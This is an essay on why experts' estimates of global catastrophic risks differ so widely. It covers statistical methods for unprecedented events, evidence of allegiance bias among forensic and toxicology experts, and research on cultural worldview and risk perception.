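# Why experts disagree about the size of global risks: incentives, worldview and intellectual background

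## How experts estimate a catastrophe without a record

In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked security specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 who replied gave answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The survey's report emphasized the average, 29 percent. In *Framing the Questions*, a review of attempts to quantify the risk of nuclear war, James Scouras concluded instead that most of the experts were wrong, since only one value can be true and most of the answers differed from it, whatever it is.

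A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or seriously harm people worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a large asteroid impact. Experts who study the same risk sometimes publish probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Some observers attribute these differences to who pays the experts, what kind of society they prefer and what their training taught them to trust. Others reply that the evidence is so limited that careful people will interpret it differently. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how experts arrive at their estimates and how much of the calculation depends on their own judgment.

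Experts usually either take a frequency from past cases or break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Many do neither openly. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2024) and found that 45 percent relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

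### Counting past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers crash. Those past cases are called the reference class, and no rule determines which ones to include. The insurer can use all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that for car accidents the estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which is acceptable to an insurer. The choice is much wider for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so before, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, observed that one could class the case with failed negotiations, with states withdrawing from international agreements, or with forced currency conversions.

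A global catastrophe usually has no precedents to count, so analysts have to count something else. One option is to count smaller events and extrapolate. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tried this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the extrapolation covers another seven. A very slight downward bend in the trend would make the result at least a thousand times smaller.

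The other option is to count the years without the event. Suppose the event has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of eighty years without it is then (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3.7 percent, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the yearly risk were higher, eighty years without the event would have had less than one chance in twenty. Surgeons use a shortcut for operations that have not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the limit as 3/n for n cases, provided n is above 30. For eighty years, this is 3.75 percent.

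Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly eighty years. The upper limit on the risk estimated from that record, 3.7 percent a year, compounds to 31 percent over a decade, so the record is compatible with the Lugar respondents' average of 29 percent and also with one in a million. The limit also assumes that the risk stayed constant, which few historians of the Cold War would grant. For extinction, the record has a further defect, which Beard and colleagues call an anthropic shadow: nobody would be left to write the event down, so recorded history would contain no extinction however likely it had been.

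Near misses provide limited information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. President Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would have gone to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. Both men had managed the crisis, and neither knew about the torpedo when he gave his figure. Scouras thinks one could still argue for either number.

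### What a person believes beforehand

Since the record rules out so little, the final estimate depends heavily on the prior, the probability a person assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence. Even priors meant to be neutral give different results. Treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible leads to an average estimate of 1 in 82 after eighty years without the catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, leads to 1 in 162. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend putting all available knowledge into the prior instead. This is sound advice for a surgeon who can draw on published studies, but experts disagree about the knowledge that would go into a prior for an unprecedented catastrophe.

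How far evidence should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Two forecasts of nuclear terrorism show how little a decade without an attack can change. In an article hosted by Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Graham Allison judged an attack more likely than not by 2014. David Albright, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, put the chance at less than 1 percent over ten years. No attack came. The probability of that outcome was at least 99 percent if Albright was right and a little under 50 percent if Allison was, so the ratio in Albright's favour is about two. A reader who had thought Allison ten times as likely to be right as Albright should still think him five times as likely. Allison had also assumed that governments would do no more than they were already doing, and he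 could fairly say that they did more. A single decade without an attack is strong evidence only against much higher estimates. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the risk to American and European cities was 20 percent a year, which implies an 11 percent chance of ten years without an attack.

### Multiplying factors

An unprecedented event may still result from steps that have precedents. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. To return to nuclear terrorism, with invented numbers, one expert gives a group a 30 percent chance of obtaining the material, a 50 percent chance of then building a working bomb and a 20 percent chance of then delivering it, which makes 3 percent overall. A colleague puts every factor ten times lower, at 3, 5 and 2 percent, and arrives at 3 in 100,000. Their disagreement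 on each step is ordinary among professionals, but multiplying the steps makes their final estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Beard and colleagues report an even wider gap, of more than seven orders of magnitude, between two estimates of the risk that influenza research will start a pandemic, though both used the same simple model.

Multiplying factors also compounds small biases in each one. An expert who halves each of six factors ends up with an estimate 64 times lower. The number of steps matters too, since twenty steps with even odds at each give an overall probability of about one in a million. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by setting even odds at each of six stages. Silver later acknowledged that the figure was far too low, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation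 between stages, since a candidate strong enough to pass one was probably strong enough to pass the next.

An analyst who has seen no failures at several steps might enter the 95% upper limit for each to be safe, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the combined result is then more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. Winkler and colleagues similarly object to using cautious limits in later calculations, and prefer a candid estimate to a conservative one.

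### How far to trust the theory

Experts can sometimes derive a probability almost entirely from theory. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, started running, critics feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists published no odds, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

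Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a listener should not simply adopt a number like that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the expert's argument is sound. The calculation yields P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument. What the listener needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula, the product of these two chances, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The allowance for flaws is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that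 top journals get.

The weak point is the other guess, the probability of a catastrophe if the argument against it fails. Nobody can measure this probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is hard to evaluate. A reader who sets it at one in a billion is back at the report's answer. Still, the formula explains some of the most extreme gaps between estimates in the field. Two physicists could agree on every equation about the collider and give figures 34 orders of magnitude apart if one quoted the calculation and the other allowed for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

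### Where the expert comes in

Every estimate described so far involved a choice that the data did not settle, and an expert's incentives, worldview and intellectual background can influence that choice.

An incentive is anything an expert stands to gain or lose, in money, career, standing or freedom to work, depending on whether others judge a risk large or small. Cultural orientation is a preference about how society should be ordered, such as for hierarchy or equality, or for individual freedom or collective duty. Worldview is a person's wider assumptions about how the world works, how fast it changes and what usually goes wrong. Intellectual background means the methods, examples and standards of proof a person learned in a discipline.

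Worldview probably matters most when experts choose a reference class. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will find eighty years of nuclear peace informative, while someone who expects new dangers every decade will discard most of those years. Experience can also narrow the class unintentionally. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) quotes a study of people on flood plains, who treated the floods they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about.

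Incentives can most easily influence the value an expert assigns to each factor in an estimate, because there is often no measurement to contradict a convenient figure. Intellectual background affects how much weight an expert gives to theory. A physicist who has spent years working with laws that hold to many decimal places may trust theory more than a safety engineer who has spent years reading accident reports. Cultural orientation can affect the scope of the question. Someone who prizes individual freedom may count the burden of regulation as a harm, while a colleague may leave it out.

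Estimates that differ in scope can also look further apart than they are, simply because their units differ. The security scholar Matthew Bunn calculated a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, while the political scientist John Mueller calculated a chance of less than one in a million per attempt. If terrorists made a hundred attempts in ten years, Mueller's figure would come to at most one in 10,000 for the decade. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, compared with nearly 300,000 for the raw numbers.

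Motivated reasoning doesn't require dishonesty. A person weighs evidence, usually without noticing, so that it supports the conclusion they want. A match between someone's beliefs and their job also doesn't show that the job produced the beliefs, because people join a field or an employer partly because of what they already believe. This is called selection. For instance, believing that AI can change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher.

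### Likelihood, harm and acceptability

When two experts seem to disagree about how likely a harm is, they may instead disagree about how bad it would be or how much risk people should accept. People often confuse these three questions in public arguments.

Beard and colleagues define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity. Scouras objects to multiplying the two for nuclear weapons, because the product hides the difference between an unlikely war that would devastate whole countries and a likelier terrorist attack that would destroy part of one city. Published estimates also refer to different outcomes. Some are for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, and others are for far less severe disasters. A virologist can think, without contradiction, that a pandemic is quite likely to kill a hundred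 million people this century and that extinction by the same virus is close to impossible.

Suppose that two experts agree on everything measurable. Both give an experiment a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. One wants to stop it, and the other thinks its benefits justify the danger. More data will not settle this, because they disagree about what risks people may impose on one another. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger the possible disaster, the smaller the probability that should count as a reason to act. The standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then prohibit almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper's reply is that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. That may be true, but it does not help with a claimed risk of one in a billion, to which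 the objection does apply. An expert who calls a risk "negligible" or "unacceptable" is judging both how probable the disaster is and how probable it would have to be to justify action.

### Telling bias from honest disagreement

The rival explanation is that experts disagree because they have different evidence, or reason from it differently in good faith. The arithmetic above gives this considerable support. Honest people with different priors will keep disagreeing when the likelihood ratios are close to one, and modest differences over each factor multiply into enormous differences in the final estimate.

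Estimates can also be far off when nobody stands to gain from them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. It then gave respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". With this format the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. titotal, who quotes the result, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward numbers a person has just had in mind. The respondents were members of the public, and experts may be less easily swayed.

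To distinguish bias from good-faith disagreement, we need observations that are much more probable under one explanation than the other. An obvious test is to have the experts pool their evidence. If they disagree because they know different things, their estimates should converge once each has seen what the others have. If a gap remains, it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because experts who started with very different priors would also still disagree.

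The direction of the gap is more informative. Honest errors should not consistently favour an employer, so if estimates vary with who is paying, even among experts with the same training and data, good faith alone is a poor explanation. Selection could still produce the pattern if experts tend to work for employers whose views they already share. Researchers can separate selection from incentive by checking whether experts held their views before taking the job or, better still, by assigning experts to clients at random and seeing whether their estimates shift.

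Comparing an expert's estimates across unrelated risks helps distinguish the effect of worldview from that of incentive. An expert who gives low figures for pandemics, asteroids and reactor accidents alike is probably generally confident that things turn out well. If the figures are low only where the expert's livelihood is at stake, incentive is the more likely cause.

Researchers can also look for a double standard by asking experts to judge a study's method before they know its result, and again after they see it. Motivated reasoning would lead experts to find new faults mainly in studies with unwelcome conclusions. This pattern too could be innocent, since a person with well-founded prior beliefs has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts them. The suspicion is harder to excuse when the expert had accepted the same method, with the same known weaknesses, in a study that reached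 the opposite conclusion.

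## How a client or employer shifts a risk estimate

Some American states can hold a sex offender in custody after his prison sentence ends if a court decides he is likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence can each pay a psychologist to score the risk. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that scores in real Texas proceedings tended to favour the side that hired the psychologist, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The cause is hard to determine from court cases, because lawyers can hire experts who already favour their side.

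### Experts with a randomly chosen client

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. The researchers, rather than lawyers, decided which side each expert would believe had hired them. According to Pacific Standard, 118 clinicians from 15 states had accepted free training in two risk-assessment tools and agreed to score files later for $100 each. Three weeks later, all but ten returned and met a retired lawyer posing as the client's attorney. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, gave a fifteen-minute talk to match, and left. Only four participants guessed that the job was a sham.

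The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) relies more on the examiner's judgment than the Static-99R does. For the PCL-R, the examiner rates twenty traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The Static-99R has ten items, mostly facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

On the PCL-R, the supposed prosecution experts scored each of the three main cases about three points higher on average than the supposed defence experts. Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes of up to d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there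 were no bias.

The averages differed by three points out of 40, but a court often hears one expert from each side, and two individuals can differ by much more. The researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29 percent of pairs, the prosecution expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce in fewer than 3 percent. Six points can easily move an offender across the usual threshold for concern, which is 30.

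The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, where gaps of a comparable size, relative to the tool's normal error, appeared in 18 to 20 percent of pairs. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* links the difference to how much each tool relies on the examiner's judgement. An offender's date of birth leaves little room for interpretation, but examiners have to judge how much remorse a file shows, and they can honestly reach the answer they hope for.

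Selection cannot explain these results, because the experts were randomly assigned to a side and the ten clinicians who dropped out did so before they met the lawyer. The study had two more serious limits. It had no neutral group, so it could not show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both. It also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of what the lawyer said. The experts earned the same fee whatever score they gave, though some may have hoped for more work.

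Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 German psychologists and psychology students to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court, and asked how credible the alleged victim's statement was. The groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, but the defence's experts put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement. More than half of the participants were students, and the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a shift of medium size or larger. Otzipka and Volbert also describe one team that induced allegiance with letters from the supposed client and another that tried letters and failed. The effect is real but does not always appear, and in their reading of earlier work it occurs mainly where the evidence is ambiguous.

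Selection also affects which forensic experts work for each side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death-penalty cases they would accept. Most (68 percent) would work for any side, while 9 percent would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution had an average support for the death penalty of 2.04 on a nine-point scale, against 3.33 among those willing to work for any side. In a real trial, then, an expert may favour the client's side before being hired and favour it more afterwards.

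### Guessing a judge's award

Experiments that pay people for accuracy make it less likely that the forensic experts knew the right score and shaded it to please the client. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review several that they ran with coauthors. They randomly made participants the plaintiff or the defendant in the same lawsuit, gave both sides the same case materials, and asked them to predict how much money a judge would award. Anyone whose prediction came close to the judge's figure earned a small bonus. Plaintiffs still predicted larger awards than defendants did. This bias also hurt the participants, because pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to reach a settlement.

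In one version of the experiment, participants learned which side they were on only after they had read the file, and their predictions were much closer together. When they learned their side should hardly have mattered if they had just been overstating their case. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating the information selectively. A plaintiff who knows her role notices the facts that help plaintiffs, so her prediction is honest but based on a slanted memory of the file.

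Roles were assigned at random here too, so selection can't explain the result. But the participants were not professionals, and a small bonus gave them little reason to be careful. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards each tended to name as comparable the districts whose salaries suited their case. Selection could explain some of this, because the negotiators had chosen their own side. The study is still useful because choosing comparable districts is the same operation as choosing a reference class for a catastrophe.

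### Toxicologists and their employers

Most experts on global risks work for employers, sometimes for decades, rather than briefly for a client. Because experts are not randomly assigned to employers, the evidence on how employers affect risk estimates is correlational.

Toxicologists rely heavily on animal experiments. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology about how far to trust these experiments. (Neil published the full version in 1992 under the name Kraus.) Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated many of the questions in Canada in 1993, where 150 of the 490 members of the national society replied. The table gives the percentage who agreed with a general statement, that an animal's reaction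 to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and a specific one, that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

| Employer | General statement, Canada | Specific statement, Canada | Specific statement, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68.2 | 42.1 | 22 |
| Universities | 71.7 | 58.3 | 48.9 |
| Government | 68.4 | 56.4 | 52.7 |

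Canadian toxicologists in industry and elsewhere trusted animal studies about equally when the question was general. When the question specified that the study had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 points elsewhere. In the American survey, industrial toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, but less confident when a test pointed to cancer. This resembles the double standard that motivated reasoning would produce.

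Part of the fall probably has a cause other than affiliation, since it also occurred among professors and civil servants. Laboratories often give animals doses far above anything people encounter, which is a good reason to doubt that a tumour in a rat predicts one in a human. The Canadian groups were also small, with 37 to 60 people in each. By a standard calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 16 points between industry and universities about one time in ten, so the case for an affiliation effect depends on the same pattern having appeared in two countries.

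Selection could explain the whole difference, because a chemist who considers most chemicals harmless has less reason to avoid working for a chemical company, and the company has little reason to hire one who disagrees. Slovic and colleagues also warn that the groups had different experience. Those in industry had worked more with human subjects and product testing, while the academics had done more research and less risk assessment. Industrial toxicologists may therefore have discounted animal results because they knew more about human ones. Neither survey can rule out this explanation, which would be a difference in intellectual background.

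### Reviews of passive smoking

The association between affiliation and conclusion was much stronger for tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles (summaries of existing studies) from 1980 to 1995 and checked whether article quality, author affiliation or other features were associated with their conclusions. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a review by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry was "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

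That number is almost certainly a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 90 percent of affiliated reviews and 9 percent of the others had found no harm, for example, the odds would be 9 to 1 and roughly 1 to 10, and their ratio would be close to 88. If the number were instead a ratio of percentages, at most 1.1 percent of the unaffiliated reviews, or about one article, could have called passive smoking harmless. Even as a ratio of odds, the difference is enormous, and far larger than any in the toxicologist surveys.

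Selection is an even better explanation here than it was for the toxicologists. A tobacco company can read what scientists have already published and commission reviews from those who doubt that passive smoking is harmful. The reviews would then overrepresent doubters, even if the money changed nobody's mind. We also know that the doubters were wrong, because passive smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. We don't know which toxicologists were right, so the gap between university and industry toxicologists in the surveys could reflect too much caution in universities as easily as too little in industry.

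### How an incentive reaches the number

An expert who wants a certain answer can often get it through the wording of the question, without inventing data. The Static-99R leaves little freedom in scoring, but an expert must still choose a comparison group and a time span to convert the score into a reoffending rate. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that these choices differed by the side for which they usually worked. Those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured figures that suggest the highest risk, such as rates over ten years or from a high-risk comparison group. Such figures can be accurate. The evaluators had chosen their clients, so the study can't separate incentive from selection, but it shows that experts keep some discretion even when using a tool designed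 to limit it.

Experts also decide which studies count. When CMPA (2013), a research centre at George Mason University, surveyed experts on chemical risk assessment, only 24 percent said that assessors often or always use consistent and transparent criteria to judge the quality of studies. Without such criteria, assessors can apply a double standard. BMJ notes that very few of the passive-smoking reviews were based on a systematic literature search, so nearly all the reviewers were free to choose what to cite.

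An analyst's rule for when to stop collecting or checking evidence, called a stopping rule, can create bias even if every analysis is honest. Suppose her method is equally likely to come out above or below the true risk, and her employer prefers a low figure. If the first result is low, she reports it. If it is high, she suspects an error, repeats the analysis with fresh data and reports the second result, whatever it is. She will report a low figure 75 percent of the time. She has made no false statement, and she was trained to check surprising results. The bias arises because she checks only those her employer would dislike.

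Loyalty probably affects all these choices. Otzipka and Volbert list a feeling of belonging to a team among the causes of allegiance, along with tunnel vision and financial dependence. In the American experiment, the job itself and a fifteen-minute talk from a stranger were together enough to change scores. The people affected seem unable to notice this influence. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores for comparison, and according to Pacific Standard, most thought that other kinds of expert were vulnerable. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. An expert's sincere belief that they are independent is therefore weak evidence that they are.

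The last route is silence, or withholding unwelcome estimates, which works even if no expert is biased. Neal notes that lawyers might call only those experts whose findings help them. Suppose a company asks ten honest experts for the probability of an accident, and their answers vary so widely that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. If the company publishes only the lowest answer, that figure will typically be less than a thirtieth of the median. Experts can have the same effect by withholding an awkward estimate because publishing it would lose them a grant or a friendship. Readers can only allow for this if they know who paid, and three quarters of the passive-smoking reviews did not disclose their funding.

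### From common risks to unprecedented ones

All of these findings concern common harms, such as cancers and repeat offences, for which scientists have thousands of cases. Distortions are probably larger for risks with no past cases. Allegiance had a stronger effect on the tool that left more to judgement, and an estimate of the risk of human extinction is almost entirely judgement. Neil and colleagues also call affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity", and the risk from an engineered pandemic is far more ambiguous than the risk from a solvent.

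How much larger is very uncertain. One could assume that bias shifts risk experts by the same fraction of their ordinary spread as it shifts forensic experts. If estimates of some catastrophe have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the largest shift that Murrie and colleagues found, 0.85 standard deviations, would separate the two sides by a factor of about seven. That is a serious distortion, but small beside disagreements of a factor of a thousand or more. Even in the forensic case with the largest effect, the client's identity accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in scores (assuming the two groups were equal in size), and the rest is disagreement among experts who believed they were working for the same side.

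Bias may instead enter at every step. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (2025) makes this argument about psychological reports, which require many subordinate opinions before the final one. Small biases also compound when an estimate multiplies factors, especially if two experts are biased in opposite directions. If one expert halves each of six factors and another doubles each, their results differ by a factor of 4,096. Nobody has tested such a calculation by randomly assigning experts to clients, so we do not know whether experts push every step in the same direction or stop once the answer looks acceptable.

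Some features of global risks might also weaken the effect. A virologist who underestimates the risk of a pandemic may die in one along with her family, whereas a tobacco consultant's readers bear the harm if he understates the risk of smoking. This gives the virologist a reason to want an accurate estimate, although her salary arrives every month and the pandemic may never come. It is also less obvious than in a courtroom which estimate an employer would prefer. A defence lawyer wants a low risk score, but a laboratory may need the public to believe both that a virus is dangerous enough to study and that studying it is safe.

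## How far cultural worldview shapes expert judgement

Forensic experts who believed they were working for the same side still gave widely different scores, so much of the disagreement among experts must come from something other than the client. Cultural orientation may explain some of it. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of life and tend to overlook those it creates. If they were right, people who disagree about whether a reactor is safe are partly disagreeing about how society should be run.

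### Group and grid

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is the extent to which people depend on one another. People compete and fend for themselves where group is weak, and value solidarity where it is strong. Grid is the extent to which rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do, and ranges from equality at the low end to hierarchy at the high end.

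Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, applies the theory to pollution in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Individualists doubt that a factory is dangerous because admitting it would invite restrictions on commerce. People who favour hierarchy also doubt it, because the danger would imply that those in charge have been incompetent. People who favour equality and solidarity readily believe the factory is dangerous because they already regard industry as a source of injustice.

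Kahan and his collaborators turned the theory into a questionnaire. It places each person on two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism (strong group). Agreeing that the women's rights movement has gone too far moves a person's score toward hierarchy, and agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life moves it toward individualism.

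Kahan also changed Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation, which was that people believe in certain dangers because the belief sustains their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of reasoning because it seems to treat a group as an agent with its own purposes. Kahan instead proposed identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which people unconsciously fit their beliefs to those of the group whose respect they need. A rancher who decides that cattle are dangerously warming the planet may lose friends, and his opinion will not affect the climate. By this account, cultural orientation shapes beliefs partly through an incentive, in this case the rancher's standing among his neighbours.

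### Who counts as an expert

Most people cannot check a climate model, so they rely on experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether values affect which experts they accept. About 1,500 American adults imagined that a friend was planning to read a book about a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The fictional author's CV listed a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences.

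Participants also read an excerpt from the book, and the researchers varied its conclusion but kept the CV the same. The climate scientist wrote either that human activity was causing dangerous warming or that the evidence was too weak to say so. A second author wrote that storing nuclear waste underground was either safe or unsafe, and a third that letting citizens carry concealed handguns either reduced or increased crime.

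In a study by Kahan and colleagues, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians accepted a climate scientist as an expert when he warned of danger, compared with 23 percent of hierarchical individualists. On nuclear waste and handguns, too, participants were more likely to accept an author as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. The researchers conclude that people's values shape what they believe the scientific consensus is. Two people could each sincerely defer to the experts and still reach opposite conclusions, because they would count different people as experts.

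Some of this could be good reasoning. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident that warming is harmless and, before reading the excerpt, gives even odds that its author is a real expert. She thinks a real expert would be right 90 percent of the time and an impostor half the time. If the author warns of danger, she should lower her probability that he is a real expert to 26 percent. If he agrees with her, she should raise it to 62 percent. A reader with the opposite belief would do the reverse, so the two would disagree about the author without either being biased.

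But this defence leaves out the author's CV. A reader who took the CV seriously might begin 90 percent sure that he was a real expert. On the same assumptions, an unwelcome conclusion would lower her confidence only to 76 percent, and she would still call him an expert. The figure of 23 percent is so low that most hierarchical individualists must either have given the credentials little weight or have been far more certain about the climate than in this example.

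Prior beliefs were less of a problem in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because about 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Kahan reports that without further information, around six in ten people thought its benefits outweighed its risks, whatever their values. Other participants first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks. In this group, an estimated 86 percent of hierarchical individualists thought the benefits were greater, but only 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians did, so the same information had moved them in opposite directions. Of all these experiments, this one most resembles the assessment of an unprecedented catastrophe, about which people also have few established opinions.

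Better reasoning does not seem to close such gaps. In 2012 Kahan, Ellen Peters and others reported in *Nature Climate Change* that Americans with more scientific knowledge and greater skill with numbers were more culturally divided over climate change than other Americans. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) cites similar results for other disputes, including gun control and nuclear power. One explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. The pattern is correlational, though, and another possible explanation is that educated people know more about what their own side thinks.

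All the participants in these studies were members of the public, and few had professional knowledge of the risks they judged. Experts are better with numbers than most people, which may increase the influence of worldview on their judgement, but they also have training and experience that most of the participants lacked.

### How much worldview explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that cultural theory explains too little to matter much. In his surveys, the worldview scales accounted for only about 5 to 10 percent of the variance in how large people judged risks to be. If worldview explained the same share of the variance in estimates of a catastrophic risk, and those estimates had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, two people one standard deviation from the mean in opposite directions on the worldview scale would differ by a factor of about three or four, so a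 thousandfold gap would need another cause.

Poor measurement may have hidden part of the effect. Sjöberg used scales derived from those of Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky, and Kahan notes that researchers have often found them unreliable. For instance, the same person could score highly on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. If only half the variation in worldview scores and 70 percent of the variation in risk ratings reflected real differences, a worldview effect that appeared to explain 5 percent of the variation in ratings would really explain about 14 percent, which is still a small share.

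Kahan also argues that we shouldn't expect a questionnaire written for Americans to work in translation. A statement about "welfare cheats" may mean nothing to a Swede, so researchers should write new statements for each country. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can always blame a weak result on the questionnaire. It also complicates studying experts on global risks, who come from many countries.

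Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist, makes a different objection, that the theory is circular. Its proponents measure a person's worldview by asking about political and social attitudes, then use that worldview to explain other attitudes that closely resemble them. For example, one statement on Dake's egalitarianism scale says that technological growth hinders sharing and brotherhood. A person who agrees has already expressed some suspicion of technology, so it is unsurprising if they also worry about nuclear power.

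Kahan has a good reply to the charge of circularity. His scales do not mention technology, and in the nanotechnology experiment participants' values predicted how they would respond to information about something most of them barely knew. Some circularity remains, since his individualism scale includes several complaints about regulation, and someone who dislikes regulation may react the same way to any new industrial hazard. The experiment shows that a general attitude affects how people read new evidence, but it is less clear whether that attitude should be called "culture".

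Van der Linden also disputes the prediction that, if people accept only the experts who agree with them, telling them about a scientific consensus should drive them further apart. He and his coauthors argue that most studies of such messages have not found this, and that messages about the consensus on climate change tend to bring people closer together. Kahan reanalysed one of their experiments and replied that the message had changed what participants thought scientists believed but had little effect on their own views. Even if Kahan is right about that experiment, the absence of a backlash suggests that values do not control how people interpret evidence as completely as the responses to the fictional scientists might imply.

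### Scientists and nuclear waste

The closest evidence about experts themselves comes from *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), which surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy, nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and wanted stricter environmental management.

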